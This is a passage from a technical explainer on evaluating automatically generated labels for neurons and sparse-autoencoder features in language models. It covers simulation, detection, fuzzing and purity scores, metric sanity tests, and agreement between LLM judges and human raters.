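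Revising the labels helped. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its label, then rewrote the label after seeing how the neuron responded. One member of the team, who had found a neuron for "don't stop", noticed that the labels tended to be too broad. A sentence such as "the buses stop here" would test whether a neuron labelled "stop" responds to the word in every context.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in the activations that would be easier to label than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulator's predictions, and repeated these steps. In layer 10 the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. So the method can produce high scores when a direction has a simple description. But the search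 optimised the score, so a high score doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses these directions for anything.

Using GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator risks rewarding mistaken labels. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that a label based on a model's misunderstanding could still score well if the simulator shares that misunderstanding. Bills and colleagues checked for a similar problem, that a label might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way people could not follow, and found that people tended to prefer the labels with higher scores.

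### Replacing a neuron with its simulation

The paper also proposed a more demanding test called ablation scoring. The researchers run the model on a text x and, at every token, replace the neuron's true activation with the calibrated prediction s(x). If the label captures what matters about the neuron, the model's output should hardly change. For comparison, they replace the activation with its overall average μ, which removes any information about the text. With m(x) for the model's normal output probabilities, the score is:

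1 − E[ AvgJSD( m(x, n = s(x)), m(x) ) ] / E[ AvgJSD( m(x, n = μ), m(x) ) ]

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. AvgJSD averages it over the tokens of a text, and E averages over texts. If the simulated neuron changes the output by 0.002 on average and the constant one by 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. A simulation that does only as well as the constant scores zero.

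Ablation scoring weights each error by its effect on the network's output, so a missed firing matters little if it barely changes that output. It still doesn't test how well the label describes the neuron's effects, because s(x) only predicts when the neuron fires. Since the score is a ratio, a neuron that barely affects the output can also score well. Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for ablation scoring and mostly used it because it takes much less compute. Later researchers largely used correlation too.

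### The same method on SAE features

Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE features a few months later. They worked mainly on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained SAEs on its residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and found the 20 fragments that activated a feature most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a label after reading five of these. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on another five highly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all.

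They accepted that random fragments alone would be better with a large enough sample. But a random sample of 640 tokens would probably contain strong activations only for the most common features, so they added the fragments with the strongest activations. The feature's activation also had to vary within each random fragment, so the score includes no fragments in which the feature is inactive throughout. Those fragments would be the clearest test of whether a label is too broad. They skipped any feature whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments.

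The paper lists the scores of the first five features in one dictionary. The order is arbitrary, so these are not hand-picked successes.

| Label written by GPT-4 (shortened) | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
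| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The label with the highest score describes a feature that responds to at least two unrelated things. Simulation scores measure whether a label predicts activations, so a feature like this can score well if its label mentions those things.

Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 SAE features with the same number of directions found in other ways, including random selection, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. SAE features scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. SAEs may work less well in later layers. Alternatively, features there may be more complex, or easier to describe by their effects on the output, which neither the explainer nor the simulator had access to.

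The researchers then repeated the scoring with random fragments only. All the scores fell considerably, though SAE features stayed ahead, especially in early layers. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than any single score. A top-and-random score of 0.5 doesn't mean a label would predict the feature that well on ordinary text.

### What a high correlation leaves open

A feature might fire on 24 of 100 tokens, four times strongly, at 10, and 20 times weakly, at 2. A simulator that predicts the four strong firings exactly and zero everywhere else misses 20 of the 24 firings but still has a correlation of 0.92. Pearson correlation is calculated from products and squares of differences from the average, and a few strong tokens contribute most of both.

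A simulation score uses information about activation strength that a yes-or-no prediction discards. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tested this with 80 synthetic features, pairing each correct label with one that swapped the contexts for high and medium activation. A method that predicts activation strength on a binned scale scored the correct label higher for 67 of the features. Methods that only predict whether the feature fires did so for at most 22.

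Simulation scoring often fails to penalise labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research organisation, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" covers all of these cases but would also lead the simulator to wrongly predict activation in "the bus stop". Top excerpts are chosen because they activate the feature strongly, so nearly every "stop" in them follows "don't" or "won't". Random excerpts seldom contain the word at all, so the label's mistakes rarely affect the score. EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall, meaning that it rewards labels for covering text that activates the feature more than it penalises them for covering other text.

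OpenAI acknowledged that its method describes a neuron only in terms of the input text, not its downstream effects. In its example, a neuron that activates on full stops might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring label could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited these same labels and found discouraging results even among the most confidently explained neurons.

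### Cheaper prompts and trained simulators

The original prompt is wasteful because it puts a number after every token and most of the numbers are zero. Lee and colleagues tried showing the plain excerpt followed by a list of its strongly activating tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the score hardly changed (0.121 and 0.124).

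They also relabelled neurons whose original labels had scored above 0.35. GPT-4's new labels, written with the original prompt, averaged only 0.23. Some of this drop is probably due to the weaker simulator, and some to chance, because neurons picked for high scores will include some whose original scores were high by luck. Yet five of the paper's authors gave GPT-4's labels for neurons from this group an average rating of about 4.4 out of 5, which suggests that a label can convince a reader and still may not give a simulator enough information to predict the neuron's activations well.

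Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, trained models both to explain neurons and to simulate them. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the best-scoring candidates. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict activations directly from a label and a text, because they had found even the all-at-once prompt too slow. They used these models to label all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the best of 25 candidates for each neuron, at about 4.6 cents per neuron.

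Choosing among candidate explanations makes a large difference. One neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The candidate that listed these fragments scored 0.86, while one about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01. Someone skimming the examples might find a vague label like the second reasonable, but its low simulation score correctly marks it as a poor explanation.

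On 100 random neurons, the automated labels averaged 0.61 and a human expert's labels averaged 0.55, both measured on excerpts not used to choose the labels. The expert was one of the paper's authors, picked as the best scorer among four people. The expert could see the score and revise, but wrote only about three labels per neuron, compared with the machine's 25, so the result is better evidence about the cost of labeling than about who understands neurons better.

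The absolute numbers depend heavily on the simulator. When Choi and colleagues rescored the same labels with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, using OpenAI's prompting method, the average for the automated labels fell from 0.61 to 0.38, still above the other labels' 0.34. Their mix of excerpts, with 20 top excerpts for every five random ones, also differed from OpenAI's. Comparing their 0.61 with the 0.151 from 2023 therefore reveals little about whether labels have improved.

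Training a simulator may also make its predictions differ from those people would make from the same label. Choi and colleagues warn that it could learn hidden patterns linking certain wordings to certain activations, and so give high scores to labels that people find less interpretable. They suggest training it on the activations people would predict from a label, but had not done so.

Researchers have kept using the 2023 method with newer models. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* method applies OpenAI's explainer prompt to SAE features with models such as GPT-4o. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to models that process both text and images, with GPT-4o as the explainer and a separate simulator for the image tokens. The score is still the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded activations.

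## Detection, fuzzing and other classification scores

Most SAE features fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a label mainly has to predict whether a feature fires at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore test whether a label can be used to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that don't, instead of using it to predict an activation for every token. This takes far less compute than simulation, which researchers had usually run on only a few passages per feature.

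They argue that yes-or-no scoring loses little information, because a predictor that gives the feature's average strength whenever it fires, and zero otherwise, would capture most of the variance in its activations. Whether it does depends on how much the strengths vary. If a rare feature's nonzero activations have mean m and standard deviation s, knowing when it fires accounts for about m²/(m² + s²) of the variance. That is 80% when s is half of m, but only 50% when the two are equal. For a feature that fires on 24 of 100 tokens, four times at 10 and 20 times at 2, the exact share is 49%, so yes-or-no scoring leaves out about half of what simulation scoring is meant to measure.

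### Four ways to score a label as a classifier

In detection, the scorer reads the label and five whole passages in random order, then returns a list of ones and zeros for whether each passage has the feature the label describes. It doesn't have to say where in the passage the feature fires, so a label can score well by describing the right kind of text without identifying the right token. The worked examples in the prompt apply labels a little loosely. For a label about American football positions, specifically the tight end, the model answer marks a passage about a tackle and a guard as a match, but not one about a defensive end.

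In fuzzing, the scorer reads the label and five passages with some tokens marked, and decides for each passage whether every marked token fits the label. In some passages the marks are on the tokens where the feature fires, and in others they are on the wrong tokens. When EleutherAI first described the test in 2024, its researchers made the incorrectly marked passages by marking random tokens where the feature did not fire. They marked as many tokens as the feature fired on in the average passage.

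Surprisal scoring involves no question. The scorer is a base model, a language model that only continues text, and it computes how probable a passage x is after the label z and after a fixed stand-in z₀ ("Various unrelated sentences"). The difference is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A label about banks, for example, should make a mention of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corp. easier to predict. If the label is right, it should improve prediction more for passages that activate the feature than for passages that don't.

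Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters turns the label and each passage into vectors. The output for each passage is the cosine similarity between its vector and the label's, which is high when the two point in similar directions. A model with 7 billion parameters gave much the same scores.

(Paulo and colleagues also propose an intervention score, which tests a label against the effects of changing the feature.)

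The four scores do not all measure the same thing. Across 800 labels, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scoring, compared with 0.44 for detection, 0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal. The correlation between embedding and surprisal was 0.79. These differences are probably because simulation and fuzzing depend on picking the right tokens, while the other scores depend more on picking the right passages.

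The difference is clearer in individual labels. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which part of the address the feature fires on. Another label, about logical operators and conjunctions, was for a feature that fires on the word "plus". It scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about potato bread that starts with "Plus" has little in common with a description of logical operators.

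### What the scores cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

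Embedding scoring needs about 4,000 tokens per feature and would cost around $50. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million features. At the Llama prices, scoring it would cost about $200,000 with detection and about $6.4 million with token-by-token simulation.

The practical gap may be wider than the Llama column shows. Claude and Llama gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude gave higher simulation scores, so Paulo and colleagues think the fair comparison is between detection with Llama, the cheaper model, and simulation with Claude.

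### Balanced accuracy and AUROC

A detection test produces four counts. True positives (TP) are activating passages that the scorer accepts, and false negatives (FN) are activating passages that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are non-activating passages that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are non-activating passages that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is

½ × [ TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP) ]

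If the label is treated as a classifier, the first fraction is its sensitivity, or recall, and the second is its specificity. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, which stops a scorer from doing well just by giving the more common answer. EleutherAI's fuzzing test had 50 correctly marked passages and 20 wrongly marked ones, so a scorer that always said yes would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

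Surprisal and embedding give each passage a number rather than a yes or no, and researchers summarise these numbers with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). Take every pair of one activating passage i and one non-activating passage j, with outputs sᵢ and sⱼ. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the activating passage gets the higher number, with ties counting half:

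AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ ( 1[sᵢ > sⱼ] + ½ × 1[sᵢ = sⱼ] ) / (number of pairs)

If two activating passages score 0.8 and 0.4 and two non-activating passages score 0.5 and 0.1, the activating passage scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

When the scorer can only answer 1 or 0, the AUROC equals balanced accuracy. With sensitivity a and specificity b, the formula gives ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b], which simplifies to ½(a + b). *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports its detection scores as AUC, but its prompt specifies answers of one or zero, so the scores are balanced accuracies. Each feature's score is based on ten top activating passages and ten random ones, so a single changed answer moves it by 0.05.

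### Rare features and false alarms

Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't depend on how often the feature fires. This makes features easier to compare, but a high score can hide a very large number of false alarms.

If a feature fires on one passage in 1,000, a scorer using its label can have high balanced accuracy even though most of the passages it flags are wrong. A scorer that correctly flags 90% of the passages where the feature fires and wrongly flags 10% of the others has a balanced accuracy of (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the feature fires on 100, and the scorer flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the other 99,900, so the feature fires on only about 0.9% of the 10,080 passages flagged.

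This share is the label's precision, TP/(TP + FP). On a test set with 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 where it doesn't, the same scorer would flag 90 real firings and 10 false ones, a precision of 90%. The correlation between the scorer's answers and the feature's firing would be 0.8 on the test set and 0.08 on ordinary text.

If the scorer applies the label correctly, anyone using the feature to detect text that fits the label would miss more than 99% of it. Typical scores are lower than in this example. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, labels written from the whole activation range had a median detection score of 0.74. Suppose a scorer using a label with that score made errors equally often on passages where the feature fires and passages where it doesn't. If the feature fired on one passage in 1,000, it would fire on only about one in 350 of the passages the scorer flagged.

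A small test can't rule out that most flagged passages are false. For half of the flagged passages in the example to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.09%. A test with 100 non-activating passages can't measure a rate that low. Even if the scorer flags none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would make 97% of the flagged passages in the example false.

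### Random passages and near misses

Random non-activating passages are easy to reject because they usually have nothing to do with the label. In the earlier example of a feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word *stop*" is too broad. If one ordinary passage in 500 contains "stop" in some other setting, such as a bus stop, a sample of 100 random passages has only an 18% chance of including at least one. Without such a passage, the broad label gets the same score as the correct one.

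A better test would include near misses, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. EleutherAI's researchers looked for near misses among passages that activate features with similar directions, but left the results in an appendix because their method did not fully account for features that activate together. They also suggested replacing an activating token with a synonym that does not activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues propose near misses too, but used random passages for their own scores. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not be used to distinguish between similar features.

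A test still needs random passages as well as near misses. A label that fails on bus stops may be right about most text, and only a random sample can show how often it gives false positives in ordinary use.

### Right token, wrong context

Fuzzing has a related weakness. With the label "the word *stop*", a scorer accepts a passage where "stop" is marked and rejects one where "the" or "bread" is marked. It gets every item right, although the label leaves out "don't" and "won't". If the wrongly marked items come from activating text, as in EleutherAI's version, every item has the correct context, so a label can score well without describing it.

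One of Paulo and colleagues' features has this problem. Its label, verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature fires on "is" in phrases such as "this is technically correct syntax". In fuzzing, where the "is" was marked, the scorer recognised it as a linking verb. In detection, where it saw whole passages with nothing marked, it rejected examples like this one and accepted unrelated sentences, including one about a neuroscientist describing some research. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores, because a gap between them can reveal a label that describes the right tokens but the wrong context.

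Fuzzing may also be harder for the scorer than it looks. EleutherAI's scorer largely failed to reject wrongly marked passages, even though the marks were on random tokens. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found fuzzing scores unreliable under every change of setup it tested.

### Testing the metrics with wrong labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scoring formulas by damaging a correct label and checking whether its score fell. They adapted the idea from the saliency randomisation tests, in which Adebayo and colleagues damaged a network to see whether the saliency map changed.

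Their opening example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of firings that fit the label, is 3/3 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of pictures fitting the label that make the neuron fire, is 3/3 for "pet" and 2/2 for "dog". A label that is too broad can therefore match the right label's recall, and one that is too narrow can match its precision. Intersection over union (IoU) is lower for both kinds of wrong label. It divides the number of pictures where the label fits and the neuron fires by the number where at least one of these is true, which gives 1 for "pet", 2/3 for "dog" and 1/2 for "animal".

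Most human studies of neurons ask only whether a label fits the inputs that activate the neuron strongly, which amounts to measuring recall. (Templeton and colleagues' "specificity" is the same quantity, with the feature rather than the label as the classifier.)

The general version consists of two tests. In the missing labels test, the researchers start with a correct label and randomly mark about half of the cases that fit it as not fitting, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra labels test, they randomly mark other cases as fitting until the number of cases marked as fitting has doubled, which makes the label too broad. They ran both tests on units from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly and fired on anywhere from half of all inputs to one in 10,000. To pass, a metric had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1,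 for over 90% of neurons in every test.

The table shows how often each score fell for the real units. The last column, from a separate experiment on neurons with known functions, shows how consistently the metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones (1 is perfect).

| Metric | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Ranking of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
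| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

F1 combines precision and recall as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision across all thresholds. Of the 18 metrics in the study, five passed: F1, IoU, the area under the precision-recall curve, Pearson correlation on a uniform sample, and cosine similarity. However, adding 1 to every activation made cosine similarity almost useless for finding the right label.

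Most of the failures occur because neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction γ of inputs and its label is perfect. Widening the label to cover twice as many inputs adds as many false alarms as there are real firings. Precision drops to a half and F1 falls by a third, whatever γ is. Balanced accuracy falls by only γ/(2(1 − γ)), or 0.0005 for a neuron that fires on one input in 1,000, because the false alarms are a tiny fraction of the inputs on which the neuron does not fire.

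Switching to a better formula doesn't help if the feature is much more common in the sample than in ordinary text. Correlation passes on a uniform sample but fails on the top-and-random sample common in simulation scoring. In the earlier example, F1 would be 0.9 on the test set of 100 passages of each kind and about 0.02 on ordinary text. Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can oversample activating text if they correct for it afterwards. In that test set, each non-activating passage would need to count 999 times as much as an activating one. A single false alarm among the 100 would then cut the estimated precision from 100% to 8%, so a useful estimate needs thousands of non-activating passages. Detection and embedding take little enough compute to make a sample of that size more realistic.

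A metric that fails the tests can still be useful. Balanced accuracy ranked the correct labels almost as well as F1 did, although many of those neurons came from the final layer of a classifier and may differ from hidden units. Adding cases at random is also an artificial kind of mistake. On one image classifier, balanced accuracy fell for none of the neurons when the researchers added random cases and for 65% when they used real broader categories, which is still well short of the 90% they required.

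Passing is a minimum condition, as Oikarinen and colleagues say. Every metric they tested compares a label with where a unit fires, so even a perfect score does not show whether the model uses the unit as the label describes.

### Purity

In detection, the scorer uses the label to predict whether the feature fires. Purity scoring in *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse, using the feature's activations to predict whether a passage fits the label.

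A language model rates natural passages as 0 (the concept is absent), 1 (partly expressed) or 2 (clearly expressed), and the researchers discard the 1s. They then rank the remaining passages by how strongly they activate the feature and calculate the average precision:

AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

At each threshold j, the precision pⱼ is the share of passages above the threshold that fit the label, and the recall rⱼ is the share of all fitting passages that lie above it. Suppose five passages, from strongest to weakest, are fitting, fitting, not fitting, fitting and not fitting. The precision at the three fitting passages is 1, 1 and 3/4, and each of these passages adds a third to the recall, so the purity is 0.92. If the two passages that don't fit had come first, the purity would be 0.48.

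Purity has no fixed chance level, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of passages in the sample that fit the label. In one set of nearly 288,000 ratings by GPT-4o, 7.5% of the passages left after removing those rated 1 fitted their label. A feature unrelated to its label would score about 0.075 on that mix.

Purity uses the same formula as one of Oikarinen and colleagues' borderline metrics, the area under the precision-recall curve with the roles reversed. That metric passed the tests on real units and on rare simulated neurons, and failed only when the concept appeared in about half of all inputs. But Puri and colleagues deliberately include many strongly activating passages, so their scores do not directly measure how pure a feature is on ordinary text.

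Puri and colleagues also rated labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that Choi and colleagues had generated with an explainer trained to achieve high simulation scores. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity, and the top 10% by simulation score had lower purity than the sample as a whole. Puri and colleagues' own labels had higher purity, but they had used FADE to improve the prompts that produced those labels.

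Either the label or the feature can cause low purity. One of their example features responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, so no short label would fit it well. But a feature that responds to several unrelated things can have high purity if its label lists them all.

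## How far language-model judges agree with human raters

In most automated scores, a language model judges in place of a person. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, regard human evaluation as the gold standard and accept a model's scores only insofar as they correlate strongly with people's. Several research teams have compared model and human scores, most of them on fewer than 110 features. Their human raters included university recruits, the researchers themselves and, in the study by Bills and colleagues, hired contractors.

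Studies report anything from nearly perfect to fairly poor agreement, partly because they compare different things. Some count how often language-model judges and human raters agree on whether a passage activates a feature, some correlate per-feature scores, and others compare opinions about how good a description or a feature is.

### Agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two judges each say yes to 10% of passages, picked at random. They will both say yes to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and both say no to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they will agree on 82% by chance.

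Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two judges each pick ten out of 100 passages. By chance, they would be expected to agree on 82% of the passages. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, and they have only five picks in common.

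Researchers usually report agreement on scores as a correlation. Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the scores' ranks, so it measures how closely two judges agree on the order of the features. Suppose a person gives five features 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, while a model gives them 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Only the last two features change places, and the rank correlation is 0.9. But if a feature needs at least 0.5 to count as interpretable, four features qualify on the person's scores and only two on the model's. A high rank correlation therefore supports using the model to compare features, but not to estimate what share of a dictionary is interpretable.

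People also disagree with each other, which limits how well a model can agree with them. A correlation of 0.7 between a model and a person is disappointing if two people would reach 0.9, but about as good as possible if two people would also reach 0.7. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of how to evaluate neuron labels with crowd-sourced raters, addresses two main problems, noisy ratings and cost.

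### Automated scores and human ratings of labels

Paulo and colleagues compared their automated scores with the human ratings of 81 labels on 700 passages. They averaged the four-point ratings for each label over at least five passages, then calculated the rank correlation between these averages and each automated score.

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
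| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 labels, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.79. Fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could easily be due to chance, but its lead over surprisal and embedding is too large to be due to chance.

The people and the scorers did different tasks. A person saw a label next to a passage and rated how well the label described it. A scorer used the label to predict which passages or tokens activate the feature. The correlations show that labels people rate highly also tend to predict activations, but they do not show that a model can replace a person on either task. Paulo and colleagues also do not report who the raters were, how many took part or how well they agreed with each other, so we can't tell how close 0.69 is to the best possible result.

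Human-written labels from the same project were no better than the models' on detection and fuzzing, but they did better on simulation, with a median score of 0.36 against 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.29 for Llama 3.1 70B. Whether language models label features as well as people do therefore depends on the score used.

### Matching verdicts and shared errors

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people and a model do nearly the same task. Their paper, *C2R*, introduces a way of training SAEs that discourages splitting one concept across several features, and it uses GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the results. To check the model's judgments, they recruited three people from a university who had high-school-level English. For each of 30 features, each person read 15 passages that activate the feature, wrote a label of up to 30 words, and marked which of 15 new passages should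 activate it. Each person gave 450 verdicts in total.

GPT-5-mini agreed with the three people on 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of passages respectively, an average of 97.3%. Jin and colleagues do not report kappa or how often the judges said yes, but this agreement is well above chance. Kappa would be about 0.94 if both judges said yes to a third of the passages and about 0.85 if they said yes to a tenth.

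The model and the human raters agree less closely on the scores for whole features. A feature's score is the share of its verdicts that are correct. The model's scores correlated with the three people's at 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, an average of 0.74. Agreement is probably lower here because the scores are so close together. The SAEs in the study averaged about 0.92, and with 15 passages per feature, a single changed verdict moves a feature's score by 0.07. A few different verdicts can therefore reorder the features, even though the judges agree on nearly every passage.

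The human raters also seem to have made most of the mistakes that GPT-5-mini made. Each verdict can be checked against a record of whether the feature fired. If the 30 features were typical of their SAEs, GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 8% of passages, but the people disagreed with it on only 2.7%. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who agrees with a wrong answer is also wrong, so the people must have made the same mistake on at least 5.3% of passages, or about two thirds of the model's errors.

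They made these mistakes even though they had written their own labels. But they had read the same activating passages as the model that wrote its labels, so neither had any information those passages left out. Jin and colleagues also replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 and found that the two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. The results therefore do not depend much on which of the two models judges, but both could still be wrong about the same passages.

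### Opinions with nothing to check them against

In other studies, there is no recorded answer to compare the judges' opinions with. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rates the proposed connection from 1 to 5, and 4 or more is a pass. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the same descriptions for 40 features, without seeing the model's ratings or each other's.

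The model's pass-or-fail verdicts matched one researcher's on 38 of the 40 features and the other's on 37. The rank correlations were 0.81 and 0.78. The two researchers matched each other on 37 features, with a kappa of 0.83 and a rank correlation of 0.87. The model therefore agreed with each researcher nearly as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

These figures may somewhat overstate agreement. Liu and colleagues chose the 40 features to include low, middle and high scores, and judges agree more easily on how to rank a very good and a very bad description than two average ones. They also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejudge descriptions from a larger set of 250 features, using the same evidence and rules. Its verdicts on the connections matched DeepSeek's only 80.4% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

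The two researchers agreed less when they had to name the kind of connection between the text that activates a feature and the output it promotes. They could say that the text and output share a meaning, have different but related meanings, or have no clear link. They chose the same option for 70% of features, a kappa of 0.58. Liu and colleagues sorted 215 features with a language model's help and their own review, and report that 70.7% fall outside the shared-meaning category. Two experts sorting these features separately would probably have disagreed about many of them.

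Liu and colleagues use the word "plausibility" for the quality their human raters judged, and it also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of the term. The raters' agreement with the model shows that both rate much the same descriptions as convincing.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports the largest and least encouraging comparison. Three psychologists and Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, judged whether each of 723 candidate features was valid. The psychologists first worked separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

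| | Psychologists kept it | Psychologists rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Model kept it | 103 | 183 |
| Model rejected it | 35 | 402 |

The paper reports that the model kept 74.64% of the features the psychologists kept (103 of 138). But the model kept 286 features, and the psychologists accepted only 36% of them. Overall agreement was 70%, with a kappa of about 0.31. A judge that rejected every candidate would have agreed with the psychologists on 81% of the candidates. The researchers concluded that the model was useful but that precision still required human oversight. In their final procedure, a psychologist checks the model's labels and refers uncertain cases to a panel of three.

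We don't know why agreement was so much lower here than in the other studies. The question may have required psychological expertise, or the discussion may have made the psychologists stricter. Either way, a model that agrees with people about whether a passage contains a round object may not agree with specialists about more abstract features.

Some studies compare automated judges with each other but not with human raters. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated 75 feature pages for coherence from 1 to 5, based on each feature's 15 strongest examples. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.83 between Llama 3 70B and a rule-based classifier. Llama was given only the five output tokens each feature promotes most, and the classifier used the same kind of token list.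 Their agreement doesn't show whether those tokens reveal much about the feature.

### Judging a feature without a label

When a label scores badly, either the feature has no clear pattern or the explainer failed to describe it. Paulo and Belrose avoid this ambiguity by dropping the label. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if nobody can describe the pattern in a short sentence.

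Their main test, intruder detection, adapts a 2009 method for evaluating topic models, in which people pick out the word that doesn't belong in a list. It works as follows:

1. The researchers divide a feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength (deciles). They draw four passages of 32 tokens from one decile and mark the tokens on which the feature fires.
2. They add an intruder, a passage that activates other features but not this one. They mark random tokens in it, about as many as in the average activating passage.
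3. The judge sees all five passages and picks the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.
4. They repeat this across the deciles. The feature's score is the share of intruders the judge finds.

Paulo and Belrose served as the human raters themselves, on 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They usually saw 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature, in mixed order so that they would not learn a feature's pattern from consecutive examples. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

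Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human raters' scores. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), reported similar results for 56 features, with 65% human accuracy and a correlation of 0.85. People mostly did better than the models. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the models do not rely on convoluted patterns that people cannot see.

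Agreement with human raters depends on the model used as the judge. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of intruders, barely better than guessing, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with the human scores, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for the stronger models. As the only judge, it would have made most of these features look uninterpretable.

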